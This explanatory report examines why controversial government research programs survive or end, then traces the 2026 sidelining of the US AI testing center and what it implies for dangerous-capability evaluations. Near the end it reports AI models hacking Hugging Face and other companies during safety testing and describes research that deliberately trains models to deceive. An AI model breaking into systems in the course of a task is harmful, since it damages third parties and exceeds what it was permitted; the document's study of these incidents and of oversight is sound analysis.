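A scandal looks worse in a new agency than in an old one, as a simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a politician starts with the equivalent of ten years' experience of similar agencies, including one scandal. If a new agency has a scandal in its first year, the politician has seen two scandals in 11 years and expects 0.18 a year in future. If the agency's first scandal comes in its twentieth year, the politician has seen two in 30 years and expects 0.07 a year, a little over a third of the rate expected after the early scandal.

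Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit. A budget balance $100 billion better, in 1995 dollars, was associated with about a 50% higher risk of closure. Closing an agency costs money at first, and its programs often continue elsewhere, even though politicians almost always justify closures as a way to save money.

Two studies found a similar relationship between a program's age and its risk of termination. Corder (2004) followed federal loan and loan-guarantee programs in the government's catalog of domestic assistance, covering all that existed in 1974 and all created later. In Corder's duration models, the risk rose until a program was about ten years old and then fell almost to zero.

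Berry, Burden and Howell found that in its first ten years a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially, but only about a 1 percent chance of ending outright, according to a discussion published by the Niskanen Center. About 15 percent of programs ended within 20 years. A constant annual risk of 1 percent would have ended 18 percent, so the lower figure fits a risk that declines after the first decade.

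Programs seem to end outright less often than agencies do, at 1 percent a year compared with almost 4 percent. Both rates are possible because Congress can abolish an agency and move its programs to another.

### The grant terminations of 2025

The second Trump administration's cuts provide newer evidence on individual research projects. Before 2025, agencies seldom terminated research grants, usually for misconduct or another serious violation, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, a survey of scientists who train younger researchers. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* that NIH terminated 2,291 grants and withdrew $2.45 billion between February and August 2025.

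Harvard held 637 of these grants and the University of California system 485, so two institutions accounted for almost half. Many scientists therefore probably lost grants more because of their employer than because of their research. Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that the cuts disproportionately affected women and early-career scientists, but this is less certain because they did not compare the terminated grants with those NIH kept.

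Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared 55,302 NIH awards that were active after the inauguration in January 2025. NIH terminated 4.8 percent of all these awards at some point, and 46.7 percent of those that named sexual and gender minorities. After Xie and colleagues adjusted for the institute, the type of award and the number of politically sensitive terms in the text, awards naming sexual and gender minorities were still 37.8 percentage points more likely to have been terminated. The equivalent gap was 3.2 points for awards naming Hispanic populations and close to zero for those naming Black populations.

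NIH dealt with many other awards by changing their wording. In March 2025 it told staff that if an award contained diversity, equity and inclusion language but did not support such activities, they should request a new application or progress report without that language. Among continuing awards whose summaries had contained a term on a later screening list, 39.7 percent lost every such term within a year, compared with 0.08 percent the year before. Scientists could often keep their funding by removing the terms, but this worked much less well when officials objected to the people the research was about.

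The name of the funding scheme mattered too. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* covers 405 terminated or frozen grants to doctoral students. Sixty percent of the grants from a scheme to promote diversity remained terminated, compared with 15 percent from the general scheme. Geography explains part of the gap, because 53 of the 136 general grants were in Massachusetts and all 53 had possibly been reinstated. Without Massachusetts, the shares are 66 and 25 percent. NIH also ended every award, regardless of research topic, in FIRST, a program that supported groups of newly hired faculty, according to *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*.

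Passing NIH's scientific review did not protect these grants in 2025. Xie and colleagues note that when members of Congress attacked NIH grants for research on sexuality and HIV in 2003, NIH rescinded none of them. The critics in 2025 ran the agency, while those in 2003 needed other legislators' votes.

### What the large studies leave out

Few of the projects in this history could have appeared in the large data sets. Lewis excluded research institutions, advisory bodies, and any program or office too small to be listed in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory. The Policy Analysis Market, for example, was only a contract under a program run by one of DARPA's offices.

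His data also contain no measure of public controversy. Party control changes little from year to year, so it may explain a slow decline in support, but it can't explain why the Pentagon dropped a project one day after defending it. The British finding about media attention comes closer to explaining such a sudden reversal, but it also concerns whole agencies rather than single programs.

Research programs also routinely end for ordinary reasons. If DARPA programs last about four years on average, roughly a quarter end each year without any scandal, a far higher rate than in any of the large studies. A researcher who counted only endings would struggle to pick out the few abrupt cancellations.

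### Comparing the cases

The table below compares thirteen decisions about programs in trouble. Two programs appear twice because officials threatened them twice. The headings have these meanings:

- **Beneficiaries:** an organized group outside the sponsoring office had a strong interest in the program and some power to defend it.
- **Statute:** Congress had authorized the program specifically.
- **Secrecy:** someone had hidden the work or who was paying for it.
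- **Review:** before the controversy, experts outside the program were already reviewing the work.
- **Leader:** the person in charge was controversial in his own right.
- **Separable:** officials could have dropped the offending part and kept most of the program's purpose.
- **Sentence:** a critic could describe the program in one sentence that would offend many people.
- **New party:** during the program, and within two years before the decision, a president from another party had taken office.

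"Part" means partly, and a question mark means that the public record does not settle the matter.

| Decision | Beneficiaries | Statute | Secrecy | Review | Leader | Separable | Sentence | New party | Program | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Camelot, 1965 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Ended | Continued as small studies |
| Policy Analysis Market, 2003 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Ended | Returned in 2011, redesigned |
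| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Part | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ended | Partly moved, in secret |
| LifeLog, 2004 | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Ended | Partly revived that year |
| ADVISE, 2007 | No | Part | No | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Ended | Commercial software took over |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Paused | Partly resumed |
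| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Survived | Grew |
| Minerva, 2020 | Part | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Survived | Continued |
| Fort Detrick biodefense center, 2017 | Yes | Part | Part | ? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Survived | Continued |
| Pentagon biosecurity program, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived | Continued |
| DEEP VZN, 2023 | Part | No | No | ? | No | No | Yes | No | Ended | Mostly stopped |
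| Minerva, 2025 | Part | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Ended | Mostly stopped |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025–26 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Ended by ban | Mostly stopped |

### Does each factor survive a counterexample?

The factor that best fits the outcomes is whether a program had organized beneficiaries. All four programs without them ended. Of the five that clearly had them, three survived, and one lost its funding for three years and then partly recovered it. The fifth was gain-of-function research in 2025, which universities and scientific societies defended unsuccessfully. They had no power over a White House that had already decided the research was dangerous. By contrast, the customers who protected Maven were military commanders, whom the Pentagon's leaders wanted to please.

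A statute protects a program less than the large studies might suggest. Minerva had congressional authorization when the defense secretary ended it in 2025, and Maven survived without a law of its own. Congress can also end what it created. It established the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and a new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995.

Four of the decisions followed a change of party in the White House, and two of those programs survived. In both cases, the administration had proposed a budget cut and Congress resisted it. Six programs ended without a recent change of party. Scandals can happen under any president, so a change of party explains deliberate policy changes better than it explains panicked cancellations.

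Four programs clearly lacked independent review, and all four ended. But review alone gave little protection, as gain-of-function research and the NIH grants of 2025 show. It may help against the charge that nobody was paying attention, but not against someone who has considered the research and wants it stopped.

Secrecy is an inconsistent predictor of whether a program survives. The lie about who was paying for Camelot started the uproar in Chile, but Maven survived after the press exposed Google's hidden role. The Policy Analysis Market and LifeLog were cancelled even though they were public. NIMD, a data-mining program that resembled Total Information Awareness, survived more because few people had heard of it than because it was secret.

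NIMD had no leader like John Poindexter, but it also got much less publicity, so it can't show how much his leadership mattered. Both programs in the table with a controversial leader were his, and most of the others that ended had no such leader.

Total Information Awareness and LifeLog were cancelled even though each had a part that officials could remove, but having such a part made it easier to keep some of the work. Whether officials can remove what critics object to also depends on the complaint. The Army dropped French Canada from Camelot when the State Department asked, but it could not remove its own involvement, which critics also opposed.

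Almost every program in the table had an offensive one-sentence description, so having one is nearly useless for predicting which of them survived. Maven was software to help the military find targets, and the Fort Detrick center keeps deadly germs. The offensive description of the Pentagon's biosecurity program was Russian propaganda. Minerva ended without one, although the Pentagon tried to make some of its studies sound ridiculous.

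The way officials tried to end a program distinguishes the survivors from the cancelled programs better than most of these factors do. All three programs threatened by a budget proposal survived, because Congress had to agree to the cuts. Whenever a department or the White House wanted to stop a program's funding and could do so alone, it succeeded. Total Information Awareness is the only one of the thirteen that Congress ended by passing a law. This pattern is consistent with the finding that agencies created by law last longer. However, budget proposals seldom follow a scandal, so the three programs threatened by them may simply have faced less public anger.

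### How much can thirteen decisions prove?

Comparing these programs can suggest why some survive, but it can't establish the cause. Most combinations of the eight factors never appear in the table, and programs usually differ in several factors at once. Programs with many users, for example, also tend to be older, larger and better known in Congress. The six programs that ended after a controversy, without a change of president, were all less than about five years old. Their age, lack of users or lack of a supporting law could each explain why they ended.

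Even the strongest pattern, the link between having beneficiaries and surviving, could be due to chance. Without the four decisions that had partial beneficiaries, nine programs remain. Five of them ended, including all four that had no beneficiaries. If beneficiaries made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 4 percent of the time. Anyone who tests eight unrelated factors has about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one pattern that strong by accident.

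The choice of cases makes this worse, because people remember programs that ended spectacularly and forget those that attracted one bad article and carried on. Suppose a hundred DARPA programs could be made to sound terrible and the agency cancelled two of them. The risk of cancellation would be 2 percent, but a history of famous cancellations would include only those two.

Knowing a program's fate makes it hard to judge its features fairly. If the Pentagon had deleted Yasser Arafat from the sample screen and kept the Policy Analysis Market, most people would now say that the offending part was easy to remove. In a fairer test, one group of researchers would describe programs using documents written before the controversy, and another group would record what happened to each program. The test would also need to include programs that were criticized but left alone.

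### Which predictors hold up best?

The ranking below gives most weight to factors that appear in both the large studies and the cases. It also includes age, which is not in the case table. Beneficiaries rank first, although Lewis did not measure them directly, because they fit the cases best and may explain why several other factors predict survival. For example, an old program has had time to acquire users, and Congress is more likely to pass a law for a program that someone wants.

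| Rank | Predictor | Effect on the program's survival | Effect on the survival of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organized beneficiaries | Strong, unless the president opposes the research itself | Strong if another agency wants the results |
| 2 | Statutory basis | Moderate; mainly forces opponents to go through Congress | Unclear |
| 3 | More than about ten years old | Moderate in the large studies; hard to separate from support in the cases | Unclear |
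| 4 | New party in power | Harmful in the large studies; mixed in the cases | Possibly harmful |
| 5 | Review already in place | Weak, but its absence is a bad sign | Weak |
| 6 | Separable offending part | Weak | Fairly strong |
| 7 | Secrecy | Harmful if exposed, but not reliably | Helps work continue after a public ending |
| 8 | Controversial leader | Probably harmful, but Poindexter is the only example | Little |
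| 9 | Offensive one-sentence description | Can't be judged, because nearly every case had one | Little |

The order of the first three predictors is more certain than the order of the rest. Someone who thinks the large studies are more relevant to research programs could reasonably rank the statute first.

### When the work outlives the program

Officials ended or paused nine of the programs in the table, and in six of those cases at least some of the work later continued. The gap ranged from one day for Camelot's researchers to eight years for the forecasting market. Lewis similarly found that when the government closes a whole agency, its functions usually move to another.

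Research seems to continue when someone in government still wants the results and can separate them from whatever caused the controversy. For example, the intelligence agencies wanted Poindexter's tools but not his involvement, and the Army wanted sensors on soldiers without recording anyone's private life. A well-placed ally in government may be enough to keep the research going, but saving the program itself usually takes public support.

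The work mostly stopped in three cases. Opponents of DEEP VZN and of gain-of-function research objected to the activity itself, so moving it to another agency would not have satisfied them. The defense secretary in 2025 likewise wanted the Pentagon out of social science. But the decisions in all three cases date from 2023 or later, and it may be too early to tell whether the work has ended for good, since the Policy Analysis Market would have seemed just as finished in 2005.

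A project can also keep its funding but lose its official label. NIH publishes how much it spends on minority health research, and it identifies the projects to include in that total using software that reads award summaries. Among continuing projects in that category, Xie and colleagues found that 99.4 percent kept the label if their summaries had not changed, compared with 15.7 percent if the summary no longer named a racial or ethnic group.

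Some of the research itself probably changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name, and found that 49 had also rewritten an aim, a treatment or another substantive detail about the group. The clinical trials changed less. By September 2026, 4.5 percent of trials linked to summaries that no longer named the group had ended early or stopped, compared with 2.5 percent of those linked to unchanged summaries. That difference is small enough to be chance.

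## What has happened to government testing of dangerous AI capabilities?

The US government still tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, but in June 2026 officials told its main testing center to stop publishing the results. The center, a small office in the Commerce Department, has not been cancelled and still has its budget. But since April 2026 it has lost two directors, and the president has put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough to need special handling. Two former officials say the White House recently asked the center's leaders to report to it informally.

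### From safety institute to standards center

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute the next month at his direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

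NIST then signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every leading AI company and did not provide for public reports on the tests. The institute could publish its findings but had no duty to, which made it easy for officials to stop the reports later.

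President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the revocation did not require Commerce to close it. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that for too long, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He said the center would evaluate and help improve commercial AI systems while making sure they met national security standards.

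The center's work seems to have changed less than its new name and Lutnick's statement suggest. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in the summer of 2026 that it was still testing and studying the most advanced models, as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. The center also managed the voluntary agreements with companies, gave them feedback on their models, tested foreign models and, in theory, coordinated other agencies' work on AI risks. No law gave it any of these jobs, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government had to listen to it.

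Some of the center's best-known reports were about Chinese models. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised this work in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He said the center had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, and had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. The administration wanted American companies to win, so it had little reason to dislike such reports.

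### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run the center. He lasted four days, and the department's only public explanation was that it had decided to move in a different direction. It gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

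The unofficial explanation is that Burns was removed because his last employer was Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. Transformer also attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

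Commerce did not object to Burns on the grounds that he had just left one of the companies whose models the center tests. That could have been a reasonable objection, but Commerce must have known his work history when it chose him. The government was also not avoiding Anthropic altogether. Mitchell cites a report that the NSA was already using the company's new model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations because of the model's hacking abilities.

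The White House began helping to run the center at about the same time. In October, a senior Commerce official told the news website The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage it. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Testing seemed to be expanding. On May 5, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described these agreements, without explanation. Transformer's sources gave no sign that the testing had stopped, so the deletion probably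 affected public access to information more than the center's work.

### Executive Order 14409 and the classified tests

That spring, officials drafted an executive order that would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed it a few hours before the White House was due to announce the signing, as CyberScoop (2026) reported. He signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

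The signed text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could submit their models.

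Under the order, a company asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to qualify. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. A company can decline to take part at any point, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

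The order does not mention the testing center. It required the agencies designing the process to consult the secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST, but NIST was not among the bodies that the NSA director had to consult about the threshold. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did.

That was only partly true, because the order's tests are limited to cyber capabilities. Trump did not give anyone new responsibility for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

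Some of this testing should stay secret, because published details could help attackers and companies could train their models to do well on tests they had seen. The criticism is mostly about who checks the testers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu would keep the final decision with government agencies but have federally funded research centers assess the tests. Several centers already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that people will find it hard to contest decisions that an intelligence agency makes in secret.

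### The end of the public reports

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The center would continue testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources.

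The White House never gave a clear public reason. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the center continue its work and publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and companies. The Associated Press later dated Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Budd had raised the matter more than a month earlier. OpenAI had also asked the government to strengthen the center.

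The center had little influence even when it did the testing. In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, and within days the government barred foreigners from using it, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Transformer reports that the testing center appears to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and that Fall had been briefed on what it could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Commerce formally issued the ban, so even the center's own department seems to have made little use of its findings.

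Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026) that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also be the center's acting director.

### The framework, the new name and the White House

The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials were by then discussing the next steps. AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier, so the risk of AI hacking was no longer hypothetical. But in October, Liu found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so outsiders still could not judge how the framework would work.

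Officials had tied the halt in the center's reports to carrying out the June order. The order's main testing provisions were complete by August, but the center had still not resumed publishing in November. Officials could reply that designing the framework is only the first step in using it. Like the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding, the halt has a vague condition for ending and no deadline.

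In the fall the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), so the new name probably had nothing to do with testing. NIST's web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and announced it shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

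On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This time a White House official gave a reason, saying that problems coordinating with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its decisions on AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, added that the center had a role in the new framework for testing models before release. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

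The Associated Press followed on November 8 with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. Two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The center had no permanent leader, some of its staff had left, and it had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

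### Money and a place in the law

The center's budget is very small for its job. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. That gives it about $15 million to spend this year, a third of it borrowed.

Several members of Congress want to give the office more money and write it into law. The main bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, comes from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) sets a deadline of 60 days after enactment for establishing a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be the office's fourth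 name. It also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

| Money for the center | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over two years | Granted |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved by committee |
| Obernolte's amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
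| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the bill would require of the center. But he withdrew his amendment because a House procedural rule barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later. The bill would only authorize the $20 million, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the center do much what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

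The bill is not known to have advanced past the committee's vote. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals are more ambitious but even further from becoming law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. The center would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats would not accept that, and it nearly ended the draft's chances, according to Transformer. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, also in Congress, includes a subtitle on the center too.

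Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Lawmakers would make this move openly, by a vote, unlike the informal move to the White House.

### The British institute

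Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few months before the US government removed "safety" from the name of its own center. The British government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

The British institute is much larger than the American center, with more than three times as many staff. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the center's funding, and the Associated Press reports about eight times. Transformer counts the American loan, so its ratio is based on $15 million in American funding rather than $10 million. The two ratios therefore imply similar British funding, just under $90 million and about $80 million.

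It also has closer ties to the rest of its government, though like the American center it has no direct power to regulate. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as interim director.

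These connections have not kept all the institute's findings secret. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. This is some evidence that the British testers are more effective, but the American center may have reported problems that the companies chose not to mention or that officials wanted kept private. Transformer is also not a neutral source, since its article argues for strengthening the American center.

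The British case weakens one defense of the American halt, because it shows that a testing institute can work closely with intelligence agencies and still publish some of its findings. Washington may have more to keep secret, since most leading AI companies are American, but that would be a better reason to withhold particular details than to stop a whole series of reports.

### Control or promotion?

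The American center best fits the last of the five outcomes that can follow a controversy, in which a program keeps its staff and budget but officials restrict what it publishes or put it under new control. Officials have done both to the center. It also shows signs of relocation, since the NSA now leads on cyber testing and three of the center's leaders may be moving to the White House, but most of its other work has stayed where it was.

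Support from OpenAI, a Republican senator and a unanimous House committee may explain why the center still exists. These supporters have helped less with getting its reports published. AI companies lose little when the reports stop, because the center can still give them private feedback on their own models.

Critics think the White House is bringing an independent tester under political control. They told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal is the best evidence for this, because he had not been in the job long enough to have done anything wrong, and the reported reason was his connection to a company that had quarreled with the administration. The deleted web page and the informal reporting arrangement also fit this view. Officials also had an obvious motive to stop the reports, because a finding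 that an American model was dangerous could embarrass them.

Nobody has shown that officials were hiding a particular finding. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal's story connects the halt to the new order and to fears of misuse. The halt also stopped the administration's reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, which it had good reason to want published. That looks more like a general move toward secrecy than an attempt to hide bad news about American companies, though a general halt would hide such news too.

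The more favorable interpretation is that the White House began to treat dangerous capabilities as a national security problem and wanted the people who understood them close by. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The government did sign testing agreements with three more companies in May, and in June the president ordered a new testing process and set a deadline, which officials met. If the center's findings had little influence on the Fable decision because its staff were too far from the White House, moving them there might help.

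This interpretation fits what has happened to testing better than what has happened to the center. The White House did not mention the center in the June order and left it without a permanent director for months. The extra money had not arrived by November. Officials could have promoted the center by giving it a director and a formal role in the classified tests, but they gave the NSA the main decision and tightened their control over the center's staff.

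Both motives were probably at work, and they are hard to separate because secrecy serves both. Officials could give better evidence of their intentions by letting the center publish unclassified reports again, including ones that embarrass an American company. A report on another Chinese model would be much weaker evidence.

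## What do the earlier cases imply for dangerous-capability evaluations?

The earlier cases suggest that government tests of dangerous AI capabilities would probably continue in some form after a scandal, because security agencies want the results. Public access to those results is much less likely to continue. Officials could protect both the tests and public access, but each way of doing so has drawbacks, and most work only if they are in place before a controversy starts.

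### How an evaluation sounds to a critic

Like the Policy Analysis Market, a dangerous-capability evaluation can sound terrible when summarized in one sentence. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a blog post about biological risk, proposes giving each participant $50,000 and a secure laboratory, having them carry out a difficult project alone, and paying a large reward to anyone who succeeds. Some participants would have help from an AI model and others would not. If a government agency ran this study, a senator could say that it was offering prizes for learning to make a biological weapon.

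The study's purpose takes longer to explain. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, such tests should measure how much risk a model adds to what someone could already do with existing tools. The study therefore needs a group without AI. If both groups did equally well, the model would have added little, although the result would be alarming for other reasons.

An official can defend an evaluation more easily than the market, because the choice is between an unpleasant test now and the chance of missing a danger that could kill people later. People accept this kind of choice more readily than one between lives and money. Prizes for success would bring money back into the choice. To avoid this, an agency could pay everyone the same amount, as the forecasting project DAGGRE did, but participants might not try as hard as a real attacker, and the test could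 understate the risk.

### Is an evaluation like gain-of-function research?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "AI gain-of-function research" for deliberately training an AI system to be harmful to learn its limits. It warns that scientists might uncover abilities much worse than they expected. It considers such work, like gain-of-function research on viruses, prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

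This describes some AI safety research better than it describes most evaluations. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by researchers at Anthropic, proposes deliberately producing failures such as deception. Researchers would first instruct or train a model to deceive, then gradually reduce that help to learn how easily the behavior arises and which remedies remove it. Kanta Subbarao made a SARS virus more harmful to mice for a similar reason. Most evaluations only set tasks for a model that a company has already built. Testers sometimes also train the model on the dangerous task to see how dangerous it could become, which is closer to gain-of-function research.

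Even an ordinary evaluation can cause an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out advanced attacks. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during safety testing, according to *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biosecurity and AI.

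In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), political consultant Joe Borelli called such incidents AI's version of "lab leaks". He thinks the government let virologists take risks without adequate safeguards and is now making the same mistake with AI companies. But he rejects a funding ban, the remedy the government chose for pathogens. He would instead require companies to report dangerous incidents and extend the president's order on AI hacking to systems they use only internally.

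The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks the comparison is too generous to AI companies. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she retells the companies' accidents as if viruses had escaped from competing laboratories, and imagines the public demanding an investigation. She objects that virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules while AI companies regulate themselves. She is right about the difference in regulation, but her claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks is harder to accept after the federal laboratory accidents of 2014.

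It is also hard to decide which AI research the term "gain-of-function" would cover. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* pointed out that the biological term refers only to particular functions, such as transmissibility, so bacteria that gain the ability to make insulin don't count. An equivalent rule for AI would have to name the dangerous functions, such as finding unknown software flaws. A rule against making models "more harmful" could stop the experiments that show whether a safeguard works, much as the 2014 pause stopped Subbarao's work on treatments for MERS.

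The current ban on dangerous gain-of-function research exempts purely computational work, so it would not cover most AI evaluations, though it might cover a study in which people handled real organisms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends judging AI-enabled biology according to its risk, which means assessing the model's abilities, the intended use, safer alternatives and the safeguards before the research begins, and continuing to review them once it is under way. This seems a better rule for evaluations than a ban or a general exemption, because two tests of the same model can carry very different risks.

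### What is different about AI

If officials cancel an evaluation of an existing model, the model remains as dangerous as before and they know less about it, whereas cancelling an experiment to enhance a virus may prevent the enhanced virus from ever existing. This difference is the best argument for testing models that companies have released or are about to release, but it does not support training a new model to be dangerous.

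Companies can also test their models without the government. OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Testing would therefore continue if a government program ended, but the companies would have more control over it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some companies let independent groups test their models for biological dangers, but access varies and the company often decides what the testers may examine.

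The quality of company tests varies too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's published biological-risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models soon reach top scores on these question sets, and what a high score implies about real danger is uncertain. Despite these weaknesses, private testing gives officials an excuse to drop a government program. The Department of Homeland Security gave a similar reason when it scrapped its data-mining program ADVISE in favor of commercial software.

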